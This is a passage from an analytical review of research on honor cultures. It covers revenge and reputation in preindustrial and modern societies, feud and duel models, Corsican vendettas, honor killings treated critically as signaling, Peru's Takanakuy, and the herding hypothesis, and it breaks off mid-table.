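Otto tested his predictions on 128 preindustrial societies and on modern regions. For the preindustrial societies, he used an existing classification of whether wrongdoing damaged a person's reputation. To identify societies that relied on revenge, he read 2,552 paragraphs of ethnography and looked for revenge that was costly, socially acceptable and a response to many kinds of offense. He drew his measures of belief from folklore. For the modern regions, he used surveys that covered 272 regions in 46 countries for reputation and 184 regions in 31 countries for revenge.

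The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The ranges cover the estimates from his different sets of controls. Changes are in percentage points of probability for the older societies and in standard deviations for the modern regions.

| Trait | Reputational sanctions, preindustrial | Revenge, preindustrial | Concern for reputation, modern | Willingness to punish, modern |
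|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized morality | −16 to −18 | no prediction | −0.18 to −0.33 | no prediction |
| Honor beliefs | no prediction | +18 to +20 | no prediction | +0.24 to +0.31 |
| Patience | −16 to −19 | +20 to +23 | −0.13 to −0.26 | +0.21 to +0.25 |
| Reciprocity | +21 to +26 | −20 to −24 | +0.05 to +0.21 | −0.26 to −0.39 |

Every estimate has the sign Otto predicted, although the modern link between reciprocity and concern for reputation is significant only after he controls for ecology or historical institutions. Most of the estimates also control for courts, using the presence of specialized judges in the older societies and experts' ratings of civil justice in the modern regions. So even among societies with similar courts, beliefs partly predict how a society enforces cooperation.

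The result for honor is less informative than it looks. Otto measures honor beliefs in the older societies by how much their folklore concerns revenge, aggression and anger compared with forgiveness and mercy. Any model would lead us to expect that societies with more stories about revenge also practice more of it. For modern societies, Otto uses a measure of honor to predict willingness to punish, but that measure already includes approval of violence and the death penalty, along with strict views on sex. The results for patience and reciprocity are better evidence because those measures don't overlap with revenge and the predictions are less obvious.

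The measure of modern reputational control is also indirect. People rate how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to behave properly and avoid doing anything others would call wrong. A person might report a close resemblance out of conscience or religion, without fearing gossip.

Revenge and reputational sanctions also tended to occur together. Among the older societies, those that damaged wrongdoers' reputations were 14 to 20 percentage points more likely to practice revenge as well, though the association was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. In Otto's model, revenge makes gossip less necessary, but gossip makes each deal more profitable and so makes honor more worth defending. The data suggest that the second effect is stronger and that many communities use both revenge and shunning, a combination that Fouka and Schläpfer's model rules out by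 assumption.

### Why the vengeful can also be the generous

People in honor cultures often prize generosity as much as revenge. *The Importance of Being Unearnest*, by Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, describes experiments that Leung and Cohen published in 2011. Among Latino and white southern participants in the United States, those who most strongly endorsed honor-related violence also walked farthest to repay a favor. Cohen and Leung also found that southern presidents and members of Congress who scored higher on martial honor, as shown by their military service, had better ratings for integrity. The correlations in these studies ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, but were negative or absent among people from other cultures.

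A punishment-based reputation cannot explain this by itself, because it gives a man no credit for generosity. Hernandez and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on a third party to the story, the opportunist, who is neither generous nor vengeful. Their simulation has four types of agent:

- Strong reciprocators cooperate and punish anyone who cheats them. In the version about honor, the paper also calls them Honorables.
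- Trusters cooperate and never punish.
- Exploitive egoists cheat and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate with them.
- Opportunists cheat when they can, offer just enough cooperation to escape punishment when they can't, and never punish.

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each side, cheating takes 4 from the victim and gives it to the cheat, and a punishment does 5 in harm. Suppose also that when two agents both punish, they feud for two rounds and each suffers 10 in harm. An opportunist facing someone who punishes offers half of full cooperation. These invented numbers follow the paper's rules but leave out a small fixed payoff and the chance that agents misjudge each other. Each cell shows the payoff to the agent named at the left of the row.

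| | Meets a strong reciprocator | Meets a truster | Meets an egoist | Meets an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reciprocator | 2 | 2 | −10 | 1 |
| Truster | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Exploitive egoist | −10 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| Opportunist | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Strong reciprocators and trusters do equally well with cooperative partners. A strong reciprocator's payoff is 6 lower than a truster's against an egoist, because he gets into a feud, and 5 higher against an opportunist, who is afraid to cheat him. So he does better than a truster overall only if there are more than 1.2 opportunists for every egoist.

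Each simulated society starts with 4,800 agents, divided equally among four types. Agents move around and interact with those they meet. They die if their resources run out and reproduce if they accumulate enough. Hernandez and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with random payoffs, but always made the punishment larger than the gain from cheating, because honor cultures demand retaliation at least equal to the offense.

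| Average share at the end | Strong reciprocators | Trusters | Exploitive egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 40.5% | 19.1% | 7.3% | 32.7% |
| No opportunists | 3.5% | 78.6% | 16.8% | none |
| No strong reciprocators | none | 0.0% | 27.6% | 70.6% |

Strong reciprocators still reached 40 percent when opportunists made up only 1 percent of the starting population. But strong reciprocators need a critical mass. On average, they ended up behind the opportunists when they started at 12 percent of the population or less, and clearly overtook them only when they started at 17 percent or more. This fits the argument that the South's first settlers shaped its later culture, but it would equally fit any custom that survives only if enough people follow it.

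At the start of the simulation, cooperating and punishing are unrelated. By the end, the correlation between them is 0.49, because most of the remaining agents do both or neither. Without opportunists, the correlation is −0.89.

Hernandez and colleagues present the 0.49 as a match for the correlations found in honor cultures, but the two may not be comparable. The figure follows from the average shares in the table, which pool 1,000 very different societies. In many of them, one or more types died out. If strong reciprocators took over half of the societies and opportunists took over the rest, the pooled correlation would be perfect, even though everyone within each society would behave alike. Leung and Cohen found their correlation among people who shared a culture, so the simulation would match it only if strong reciprocators and opportunists often survived together in the same society.

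In a second simulation of 3,000 runs, punishment no longer had to exceed the gain from cheating. Harsher punishment was then associated with less voluntary cooperation, meaning dealings in which both agents cooperate without being forced to. Harsher punishment makes feuds more damaging, so strong reciprocators die off and opportunists replace them. Demanding more from opportunists in exchange for peace also reduced voluntary cooperation, mostly by driving out trusters.

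When punishment was so mild that being cheated was worse than a feud, strong reciprocators averaged 64.5 percent of the population and opportunists less than 3 percent, and the correlation between cooperating and punishing disappeared. In this model, generosity and revenge go together only where feuds are ruinous, which is also where cautious people have the most reason to become opportunists.

To test whether real people would respond to the same incentives, Hernandez and colleagues recruited 418 American adults online for a 50-round game. Players believed they were among 34 participants, but all their opponents were computer programs. In each round they chose one of the four strategies, identified only by number, after studying a table of payoffs in points worth money.

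| Condition | Strong reciprocator | Truster | Exploitive egoist | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild punishment | 30% | 14% | 7% | 48% |
| Medium punishment | 26% | 15% | 8% | 51% |
| Severe punishment | 18% | 14% | 10% | 58% |
| Medium, no opportunists | 15% | 61% | 24% | not available |

As in the simulation, severe punishment made people choose strong reciprocity less often and opportunism more often. Strong reciprocity also became less popular when opportunism was removed, but it fell by only 11 percentage points, compared with 37 in the simulation. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that some people keep responding in kind even when it no longer benefits them. When opportunism was available, it made up about half of all choices, far more than the simulation predicted, perhaps because people dislike risk.

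The experiment shows that people given a table of payoffs change their choices roughly in line with the incentives. It is weaker evidence about the origin of honor, since the players were not choosing how to live among neighbors who knew them. Removing opportunists also removed the players' own most popular option, so many had to choose something else regardless of what their opponents did.

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the link between generosity and revenge. An honor code may require both, so people who accept the code do both and people who reject it do neither. The two explanations make different predictions for an honor community with very few opportunists. If the code creates the link, the most generous members should still be the most vengeful. If the payoffs create it, the community should come to consist of trusting people and bullies, with the generous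 least likely to take revenge.

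## Do feuds and duels limit violence or prolong it?

When both sides in a quarrel live by an honor code, each act of revenge is also a new offense. A herder who wounds a thief may deter other thieves, but the thief's brothers may then have to take revenge on the herder. So whether honor restrains violence depends partly on what happens after the first retaliation.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

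Imagine two families, the Aldis and the Brunis, who each season do to the other family what it did to them the season before. They live in peace until an Aldi ram falls off a cliff and the Aldis conclude that the Brunis killed it.

| Season | What happens | What the Aldis believe | What the Brunis believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An Aldi ram falls to its death | The Brunis attacked us | Nothing happened |
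| 2 | The Aldis kill a Bruni ram | We answered an attack | The Aldis attacked us |
| 3 | The Brunis kill an Aldi ram | The Brunis attacked us again | We answered an attack |
| 4 | The Aldis kill a Bruni ram | We answered an attack | The Aldis attacked us again |

Both families think they are only defending themselves. The Aldis may come to suspect that the first ram simply fell, but they still need to retaliate if their neighbors blame the Brunis, because ignoring a supposed attack damages their reputation as much as ignoring a real one.

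Suppose each blow has a chance b of going unanswered, because the victims take it for an accident or accept compensation. One mistake then leads to 1/b blows on average, which is 100 if b is 1 percent but only 4 if b is 25 percent. Mistakes can also overlap. If the Aldis misread another accident while it is the Brunis' turn to strike, both families will attack in the same season, and two feuds will run side by side.

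Suppose each family attacks exactly when it believes the other attacked the season before. Let a be the chance that a family sees an attack where there was none, and b the chance that it misses a real one. In the long run, each family attacks in a share a/(a + b) of all seasons. If a and b are both 1 percent, that share is half. It is still half if both are 0.1 percent, because rarer mistakes make feuds last longer as well as peace.

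Retaliation can escalate when families exaggerate their losses. Suppose each family thinks its losses are a quarter larger than they are and retaliates in full. If the first blow does 1 unit of harm, the next four do 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44. If custom instead limits revenge to 60 percent of the harm a family believes it has suffered, each blow does three quarters as much harm as the one before, and the whole feud does only four times as much harm as the first blow.

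Broadstreet's *Revenge* describes this danger without a model. Disproportionate revenge invites counter-revenge, which can escalate quickly where whole kin groups take part. The post adds that the prospect of escalation is a further deterrent. That prospect may well deter people considering an attack, but it can't prevent an accident.

Many feuding societies have customs that would help the Aldis and the Brunis. First Things' *Art of the Feud* quotes a list of common features of feuds, including limits on whom avengers may target, a rough equivalence between offense and response, and accepted ways of settling. Equivalence keeps the blows from growing, and settlement raises the chance that a blow goes unanswered. In Iceland, the threat of feud also enforced arbitrated settlements and legal judgments, because there was no government to do it.

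### Why feuds take turns

Thrasher and Handfield argue that concern for reputation makes feuding families take turns attacking. A family that has suffered an attack must retaliate to clear its name. Once it has, its honor is safe and the other family's is in doubt, so only one family at a time has a reason to strike. Thrasher and Handfield would expect violence over land to grow into open war or die out, but a feud can go on for a long time without doing either.

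Thrasher and Handfield base this argument on the Kreps-Wilson game, but in that game one side always attacks and the other always defends. They add the exchange of roles only in words. The argument also requires both families to agree on whose turn it is, and a second mistake can destroy that agreement.

Even an orderly feud can be deadly. Handfield and Thrasher, citing the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied Montenegro, note that a cycle of retaliation can kill dozens of people over several decades. Taking turns may limit deaths in any one month while allowing the feud to continue after the people who began it have died.

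Honor codes can also restrain people who are too eager to fight. Thrasher and Handfield point out that an honorable man uses violence only when the norms call for it, and that honor societies fear "mad dogs" at least as much as cowards. In American prisons, gangs require their members to get permission before attacking anyone, because unplanned violence causes problems for other inmates.

### How often Corsicans took revenge

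In *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, the sociologist Roger Gould found from court records that people in nineteenth-century Corsica rarely avenged a murder, even though the island was famous for its vendettas. Revenge typically followed only when several people had taken part in the original attack or when it had harmed someone outside the dispute. Revenge seldom went beyond the nuclear family, and when it did, the avengers were correspondingly distant relatives of the original victim.

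Gould concludes that avengers were trying to show that their family was as united as the offender's. This would explain why group attacks mattered so much. A man who kills alone reveals little about whether his brothers would fight for him, so the victim's brothers have no show of unity to match. Avengers also chose targets for specific acts of solidarity with the offender, not merely for being related to him. In *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity*, also based on Corsican court documents, Gould argues that researchers overestimate how often groups fight because they overlook how hard it is to get members to join in.

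Corsicans were therefore far more selective than the Aldis and the Brunis, and their revenge was proportionate, which should have kept feuds small. But Corsica was still violent. In *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, the historian Stephen Wilson (2019) counts at least 65 feuds over the century. From 1826 to 1831, the rate of crimes against the person was nine times that in the rest of France. Around 1890, Corsica's homicide rate was still four or five times that of the Seine, the French department with the next highest rate.

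Gould's and Wilson's findings are compatible if the fear of revenge discouraged relatives from joining a quarrel without stopping individuals from killing each other. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that the threat of vengeance kept people from killing at all. Corsica might have been even more violent without feuding, but its homicide figures provide little evidence that feuding limited violence.

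### When a group punishes its own members

A family can also cut a feud short by punishing the relative who caused it, which leaves the other side with less to avenge. Prison gangs similarly discipline members who endanger the gang's reputation, because each gang answers for its members' conduct. Thrasher and Handfield, citing the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, say that such policing can be remarkably effective when information is unreliable. One likely reason is that a group knows better than its rivals which of its members did what, so it is less likely to punish the wrong person and start another round of violence.

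Thrasher and Handfield classify this policing as a purification norm, along with honor killings of women. They think a family that kills a daughter for breaking sexual norms is trying to convince other families that its remaining children are good marriage partners. The killing is a believable signal because the family's loss is so extreme.

In one model, a scandal about a young woman's relative has put her marriage in doubt. Her family knows whether she follows the community's sexual norms, but the groom's family does not. The marriage is worth 1 to her family if she follows them and a smaller amount, *b*, if she does not, because the truth may come out later. The groom's family gets 1 from marrying a woman who follows the norms, 0 from marrying one who does not, and *a* from refusing. Punishing the relative lowers the payoff of the bride's family by *c*. If *c* is between *b* and 1, punishment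 is worthwhile only for a family whose prospective bride follows the norms, so the groom's family can trust it as a sign that she does.

The table uses invented values that fit these conditions: a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8.

| Share of brides who follow the norms | Payoff to | No signal | With signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Groom's family | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | Family of a bride who follows the norms | 0 | 0.2 |
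| 40% | Family of a bride who does not | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Groom's family | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 60% | Family of a bride who follows the norms | 1 | 0.2 |
| 60% | Family of a bride who does not | 0.6 | 0 |

Thrasher and Handfield claim that honor norms can be more efficient than having no signal, but they make this claim only for purification norms. In their model, when only 40 percent of brides follow the norms, grooms' families refuse every marriage unless they see a signal, so the signal makes some families better off and none worse off. About feuds, they say only that the violence may not be entirely gratuitous and that the property rights of a modern state are almost certainly a better solution.

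When the share rises to 60 percent, grooms' families would accept marriages without a signal. Brides' families would be much better off if nobody used the signal, but a family that gives it up alone looks as if it has something to hide. The killings can therefore continue after the conditions that made them useful to families have gone.

The table counts the murdered woman's death only as part of her family's cost of 0.8, so the efficiency claim leaves out the person who loses most. Thrasher and Handfield call the practice an injustice. Their model also doesn't explain why the signal has to be a killing, since any sufficiently large sacrifice would work. They suggest families choose killing because it deters other relatives and permanently removes the source of the scandal.

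They see more hope in changing what families look for in a bride than in attacking the violence alone. They cite the precedent of Chinese footbinding, which parents practiced because they thought their daughters could not marry without it. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, the practice collapsed quickly once a concerted effort changed the convention.

### The duel as a test of standing

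Thrasher and Handfield class the duel as purification violence, although it looks like revenge for an insult. European aristocrats had fairly secure property rights, so they needed a fearsome reputation less to protect what they owned. Thrasher and Handfield turn to the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed for an alternative explanation.

Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that dueling screened for investments in social capital that nobody could observe directly. Social capital here is roughly the connections and standing that made a man a reliable partner in politics, where patrons handed out positions. Men with a lot of social capital had the most to gain from staying in the political class, so they would risk their lives to prove that they belonged. Men with little would decline the duel and drop out of that class.

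Suppose each duelist has a one-in-14 chance of dying and counts death as a loss of 140. His expected loss from a duel is then 10. The duel screens out pretenders if a place in politics is worth more than 10 to a well-connected man and less than 10 to a pretender. This fails if duels are harmless, because pretenders will fight too, or if they are so deadly that even well-connected men refuse.

This theory explains several features that would be odd in a contest of strength. The insults were often trivial, the weapons were inaccurate, and each man had a second, a friend who represented him and helped arrange the fight. The ritual gave both men a similar chance of dying instead of revealing who was more dangerous. The theory also explains why the duel declined when bureaucracies began to appoint people on merit, since proving social capital was then worth less.

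### Why southern duelists chose bad pistols

American dueling pistols had short, smooth barrels and often misfired, although better guns were available. Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023) argue in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* that using these pistols made duels more useful in the South before the Civil War. They identified 56 U.S. senators who took part in at least one affair of honor, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated dueling. Of the 41 who came under fire, three died. An 1836 estimate put a duelist's risk of death at one in 14. In eighteenth-century Ireland, the risk was about 6 percent with pistols and 39 percent with swords.

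Southern duels often grew out of public contests such as elections. In the model, two rivals compete for the public's esteem, and each can improve his chances by attacking the other's character, which Ahn and colleagues call libel. Either man can then issue a challenge. A duel exposes both to the same risk of death and cancels part of the libel, because the public considers the matter honorably closed. Refusing a challenge damages a man's reputation so much that nobody refuses.

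An invented example shows why the risk of death matters. Two candidates are evenly matched, and each values winning at 100 and counts death as a loss of 200. One can raise his chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent by slandering the other, but a duel would bring it back down to 55 percent. Leaving aside the risk of death, the slandered man gains 15 by dueling, so he issues a challenge if that risk is below 7.5 percent. Even with a duel, the slanderer gains 5 compared with keeping quiet, so he is willing to provoke one only if his risk of death is below 2.5 percent.

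| Risk of death for each man | Would the slandered man issue a challenge? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Yes | Slander and duels |
| 2.5% to 7.5% | Yes | No slander and no duels |
| Above 7.5% | No | Slander without duels |

Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated their more detailed model with risks from 0 to 10.4 percent. As the risk rose from zero, libel fell, though some men died in duels. At higher risks, fewer men issued challenges, so deaths per contest fell but libel increased again. Risks in the middle of the range were best, because for any risk that was lower or higher, some middle risk produced the same number of deaths with less libel.

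The model may be wrong about what duelists were fighting for. With a one-in-14 risk of death, the slandered man in the example challenges only if he counts death as a loss of less than 210, little more than the value of two elections. Real duelists were presumably defending their standing for the rest of their lives. In the model, refusing a challenge is ruinous, but letting a slander pass brings no shame. If it did, men would issue challenges even if the weapons were deadlier.

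Inaccurate pistols fit both this theory and Allen and Reed's, because a screen also requires a moderate risk. Ahn and colleagues object to Allen and Reed's theory because they found no duels that led to patronage appointments, and because a man could hold office without having fought. But they also quote an 1859 article in *Harper's Weekly* according to which politicians in many states could not win votes if they refused to fight. That resembles Allen and Reed's screen, with voters in place of patrons.

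Ahn and colleagues also collected 130 reports of duels and challenges from the *New York Times* and the *Richmond Daily Dispatch* between 1860 and 1865. Just over a third of the reports that gave a cause described a political dispute. In the simplest comparison, political disputes were 28 percentage points less likely than others to lead to a duel. Seconds may have helped prevent duels, since they could negotiate a compromise without making either man look weak, as Barry O'Neill argued in 2003.

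These data support the idea that a challenge could often end a dispute without bloodshed. They don't test whether the threat of a duel reduced libel, because they don't measure libel. Less libel, as the model defines it, probably would not always be good for the public either, because a politician who can challenge anyone who questions his honesty can deter true accusations as well as false ones. Several duels arose from the Yazoo land deal, in which Georgia politicians tried to sell seized Creek land cheaply to a company that many of them held stock in.

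Whether duels limited violence depends on what southern men would have done instead. In 1878, Barnwell Rhett, an admirer of the dueling code, complained that street fights were fifty times as deadly. His figure isn't a reliable measurement, but a duel did have rules, negotiators and a natural end after each man had fired a shot. Unlike a feud, it usually left neither side with a reason to retaliate, even if someone had died.

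Dueling in the South ended abruptly. Ahn and colleagues found at least five duels involving senators in every decade from 1800 to 1860, and none in the 1860s. They mainly credit the stronger courts and government that followed the Civil War. But newspaper reports of duels were already falling steeply during the war, so better courts can't be the whole explanation.

In the North, dueling had nearly disappeared decades earlier, after Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804. Northerners came to find it ridiculous, which in the model is enough to end it, because a challenge is useless if the public doesn't think a duel clears a man's name. Even in the 1860s, 8 of the 80 *New York Times* articles mocked or strongly condemned dueling, while none of the 50 in the Richmond paper did. Kentucky made dueling, once a way to prove oneself fit for office, a bar to holding it. As of 2023, its officeholders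 still had to swear that they had never fought a duel.

### A fight every Christmas

In the Peruvian highlands, people settle disputes at Takanakuy, a festival of public brawling held each Christmas. Escalante and March (2019) argue in *Fighting on Christmas* that the fights resolve conflicts that Peru's courts cannot or will not settle. In their account, the festival prevents other violence and gives the community a credible way to enforce its rules, because the fights are public, orderly and socially accepted.

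Takanakuy would help the Aldis and the Brunis in two ways. Its fixed date gives an angry family a reason to wait, and by Christmas that family may have learned that the ram fell. A fight in front of the whole community also lets both families treat the matter as closed. Private revenge, by contrast, looks like a new attack to the family that suffers it.

The case that Takanakuy limits violence is therefore stronger than the case that blood feuds do. Still, Escalante and March rely on fieldwork, journalism and reports, which are better evidence of how people use the festival than of how violent their communities would be without it. The festival may also lead some people to keep quarrels going until Christmas that they would otherwise have forgotten.

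## Do herding economies produce honor cultures?

According to the herding hypothesis, weak courts like those in the Peruvian highlands produce an honor culture mainly where people also own property that is easy to steal.

The condition for retaliation in the worked example leads to a similar prediction. It depends on the loss per attack, L, and the share that authorities compensate, q, only through the net loss, (1 − q)L. Suppose a herder loses 10 in each theft, a farmer loses 5, and all other values are the same as before. The table shows how much the future safety gained by retaliating is worth to each. Retaliation costs 20, so only the herder without authorities should retaliate.

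| | No authorities | Authorities make good half of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| Herder | 45 | 13.5 |
| Farmer | 13.5 | −2.25 |

Under the same authorities, honor should be stronger where theft is easier. But a herder who can turn to authorities has just as much reason to retaliate as a farmer who cannot. Researchers who compare remote herders with farmers near a court therefore cannot tell whether theft or law explains the difference.

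Not every model supports the prediction that herding economies produce honor cultures. In Silverman's model of street crime, attackers ignore reputations once robbery is profitable enough. The agents in Nowak and colleagues' simulation have nothing to steal, although *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* cites the simulation as formal support for the idea that a herder benefits from looking aggressive.

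### Herders and farmers of the same people

In *"Cultural" vs. "Ecological" Factors in the Expression of Values*, the anthropologist Edgerton (1965) surveyed herding and farming communities within each of four East African peoples: the Kamba and Pokot of Kenya, the Hehe of Tanzania and the Sebei of Uganda. This let him compare people who shared much of their language and ancestry but made their living differently. He concluded that some of their values, attitudes and personality traits came from their economies.

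Linquist considers this perhaps the best evidence that herding and farming favor different cultures. The eight communities were fairly isolated from one another, yet herders of different peoples gave similar answers to many of Edgerton's questions, and farmers answered differently from herders. The review *Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor* (Uskul and Cross, 2020) describes the herders as more independent, aggressive, self-reliant and tough than the farmers.

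Toughness is different from a duty to avenge insults, and herding could make people tough even without the threat of theft. Edgerton and his teacher, Walter Goldschmidt, also pointed to the work itself, since herders have to find food and water for their animals and endure hardship. In 1977, Lott and Hart suggested that a man who has to dominate cattle may become more assertive with people too.

Goldschmidt also thought that farmers had more reason than herders to control their tempers, because farmers cannot easily move away from their neighbors and need their help with harvesting and defense. In the worked condition, this raises a farmer's C, the cost of retaliating. Farmers could then be more peaceful than herders even if crops were as easy to steal as cattle.

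Edgerton's design holds the law constant better than most, because the herders and farmers of one people presumably lived under the same government. But herders usually live farther apart, so they may have had more trouble reaching the police.

### Killings and insults in the American South

Nisbett and Cohen's first piece of evidence, as Uskul and Cross summarize it, is that white men in the rural areas and small towns of the South committed more homicides that grew out of arguments than their northern counterparts did, but not more homicides during robberies or other felonies. If southerners were simply more violent or more lawless, both kinds should have been more common.

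Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues then tested how southerners react to an insult. Their three experiments had 83, 173 and 148 participants, all white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of the students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 33 percent in insulted northerners. It rose by about 40 percent in students from either region who were not insulted.

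In the third experiment, another man walked toward each student in a corridor too narrow for both. Insulted southerners let him come within about 3 feet before stepping aside, whereas southerners who had not been insulted gave way at about 9 feet. Northerners gave way at about 6 feet whether or not anyone had insulted them. The southerners were more polite than northerners until someone insulted them, which is how people might behave where giving offense is dangerous.

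These experiments are good evidence that a regional culture affects how men react to insults, but not evidence of where that culture came from, because the students owned no herds and lived in a town with police. Comparing killings in the North and the South doesn't isolate the effect of herding either, since the regions differ in many other ways.

A better test compares different parts of the South. In a 1992 dissertation, A. L. Reaves found that white men committed substantially more homicides in the South's historical herding regions than in its farming regions. But in 2000, Chu, Rivera and Loftin found no discernible relationship between herding regions and homicides by white men after accounting for how poverty was distributed among white people.

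This is a serious objection, because dry or hilly land unsuitable for crops can lead people to herd and also keep them poor. Poverty could then explain the killings without any code of honor. Still, if herding and poverty occur in nearly the same places, no statistical method can separate their effects precisely, so the failure to find a relationship is weaker evidence than it seems. Uskul and Cross cite two other studies that also found no support for the herding explanation, and note that researchers have called for more direct historical measures of herding.

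Later studies have been more favorable. In 2009, Baller, Zevenbergen and Messner used the number of Presbyterian churches in 1850 as a sign of Scots-Irish settlement. In areas where agriculture was mostly related to herding, the number of churches predicted argument-related homicides between 1983 and 1998. In 2014, Pauline Grosjean also found that white people committed more homicides in areas that the Scots-Irish had settled. These results support the claim that migrants brought an honor culture with them, but they are less informative about why the migrants' ancestors had one. None of the southern studies described here can separate the effect of easy theft from that of distant courts, because the frontier had both.

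### Herders' descendants around the world

The largest test of the hypothesis is *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, whose 2025 version is by the economists Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke, Armin Falk, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. They measure herding using the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of how ethnic groups lived before industrialization. A group's dependence on herding is the share of its living that came from animals, as long as its main animal was one taken to pasture, such as sheep, cattle or camels. This share averages 14 percent across 1,127 groups. About a third had almost no herding, and about 5 percent got more than half their living from it.

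The economists use language to connect these groups to people alive today. They link Portuguese speakers in Brazil to the Portuguese, for example, because the hypothesis concerns ancestry more than location. They count armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 in the territory of each of 7,036 language groups. They leave out wars between governments, since generals choose where to fight them for strategic reasons.

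They compare groups within the same country and find that a group one standard deviation more dependent on herding, or about 15 percentage points, has about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict. They translate this into 0.13 additional conflicts per group over the whole period. The 0.13 figure applies to a group with almost no conflict, because the analysis compresses large conflict counts much as a logarithm does. For a group with hundreds of conflicts, the same estimate means about 15 percent more.

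The pattern also holds for civil conflicts, in which one side is the government. If a policeman kills someone while extorting money and the victim's brother kills the policeman, both killings count as civil conflict. Half of these conflicts killed no more than two people, and 82 percent lasted a single day.

Herding could also cause conflict because migrating animals trample crops. Nunn and Eoin McGuirk found this effect in earlier work, mostly on farmers' land near herders. But in the newer data, herding generally predicts conflict even among groups that don't migrate, and it also predicts conflict outside the growing season.

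Another possibility is that violence led people to herd, since a family in danger can move its animals but not its fields. In the 2021 version of the paper, Enke and colleagues answered that the environment largely determines who can herd. An index of how well land suits herding correlated at 0.59 with actual dependence on herding.

The 2025 version mentions the index but does not rely on it. The index doesn't cover the Americas, and it uses geography to predict the same ethnographic records of herding that the economists already use, so it may reproduce any bias in them. To guard against reverse causation, the economists now rely mainly on the age of the records, which describe life before industrialization, so conflicts since 1989 can't have caused the herding. Much older violence could still explain the link between herding and conflict if it encouraged herding and continued to the present.

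### Revenge or longer wars?

If honor explains the link, herders' descendants should differ from other people mainly in how they respond to attacks. The economists therefore checked whether each language group had seen a conflict in the previous year. Past dependence on herding made practically no difference to conflict in groups that hadn't, but among groups that had, those with more herding in their past had more new conflict. This difference was largest right after a conflict and disappeared by about the fourth month in the monthly analysis, or after about 40 days in an analysis of ten-day periods.

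The economists see this as consistent with deterrence. Potential attackers know that herders retaliate, so herders don't suffer more first attacks than other people. Some attacks still happen through misunderstanding or shortsightedness, and herders then retaliate. The feud between the Aldis and the Brunis started the same way.

It is hard to confirm deterrence from equal rates of first attacks, though. Herds tempt thieves, so the rates could be equal because herders' fierce reputation offsets the temptation, or because neither the herds nor the reputation has much effect on armed conflict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study herders who are known not to retaliate.

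Anything that makes conflicts harder to end would also produce this timing. To show that revenge is the reason, the economists searched descriptions of African conflicts for words related to revenge, retaliation and punishment. They sorted language groups into those with no conflict, those with conflicts but no mention of revenge, and those with at least one conflict described as revenge. Dependence on herding strongly predicted whether a group had a conflict described as revenge, but had almost no effect on the chance of having only other conflicts.

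This result is less conclusive than it looks because having more conflicts would make herders' descendants more likely to end up in the revenge class, even if no greater share of those conflicts were vengeful. Only 1,973 of 129,964 descriptions (1.5 percent) mention revenge. At that rate, a group with 10 conflicts has a 14 percent chance of at least one such description, and a group with 100 has a 78 percent chance.

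Another check avoids this problem by comparing individual conflicts. Descriptions of conflicts that mention herding are more likely to mention revenge, even after the economists account for country, year, source and length. But this check concerns people involved in herding now, not the descendants of herders.

### Attitudes and folktales

The economists also looked for signs of an honor culture in people's beliefs. They used the Global Preferences Survey, in which people in 76 countries reported how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge for a serious injustice even if they would lose something by doing so. To measure older beliefs, they used a catalog of 2,564 folktale motifs and counted the concepts related to violence, deterrence, punishment and revenge in each group's stories. They also used anthropologists'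 ratings of whether 60 preindustrial societies disapproved of, tolerated, accepted or valued violence.

The table shows how much each outcome rises with a one-standard-deviation increase in dependence on herding. The ranges cover estimates for different versions of the outcome, with and without controls.

| Outcome | Sample | Increase, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict worldwide | About 7,000 language groups | 0.09 to 0.11 |
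| Armed conflict in Africa | About 2,300 language groups | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Honor-related concepts in folklore | About 1,100 ethnic groups | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Acceptance of violence | 60 societies | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Willingness to punish or take revenge | About 74,000 people | 0.04 to 0.07 |

All of these effects are modest. On the survey's 10-point scale for revenge, someone whose ancestors lived entirely by herding would score only about one point higher than someone whose ancestors kept no herds.

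The revenge question comes closest to honor, but it has the weakest link to herding. The estimate is only marginally significant, and it loses significance if the economists allow for similarities among people in the same country. Herding predicts willingness to punish people who treat *others* unfairly at least as well as it predicts revenge. That suggests a general taste for punishing wrongdoers rather than an honor code, which requires a man to avenge wrongs against himself or his family.

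People whose ancestors herded were also more likely to believe that others have only the best intentions, which is surprising if their culture developed to deter thieves. The economists suggest that people take special care not to wrong each other where doing so can start a cycle of violence. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

Among the 60 rated societies, those that depended more on herding were more accepting of violence against outsiders, but not clearly more accepting of violence within the local community. This pattern fits poorly with most of the models, in which honor governs quarrels among people who know each other's reputations. Acceptance of violence against outsiders may instead come from raiding, which gives herders a use for violence even if they never need to deter thieves. Moritz notes that African herders have historically used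 aggression to rebuild their herds after major losses.

### Four explanations of the same pattern

Linquist compares four explanations of how herding might lead to honor cultures. They differ in how a readiness to answer insults with violence develops and gets passed on.

| Explanation | Why people answer insults with violence | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
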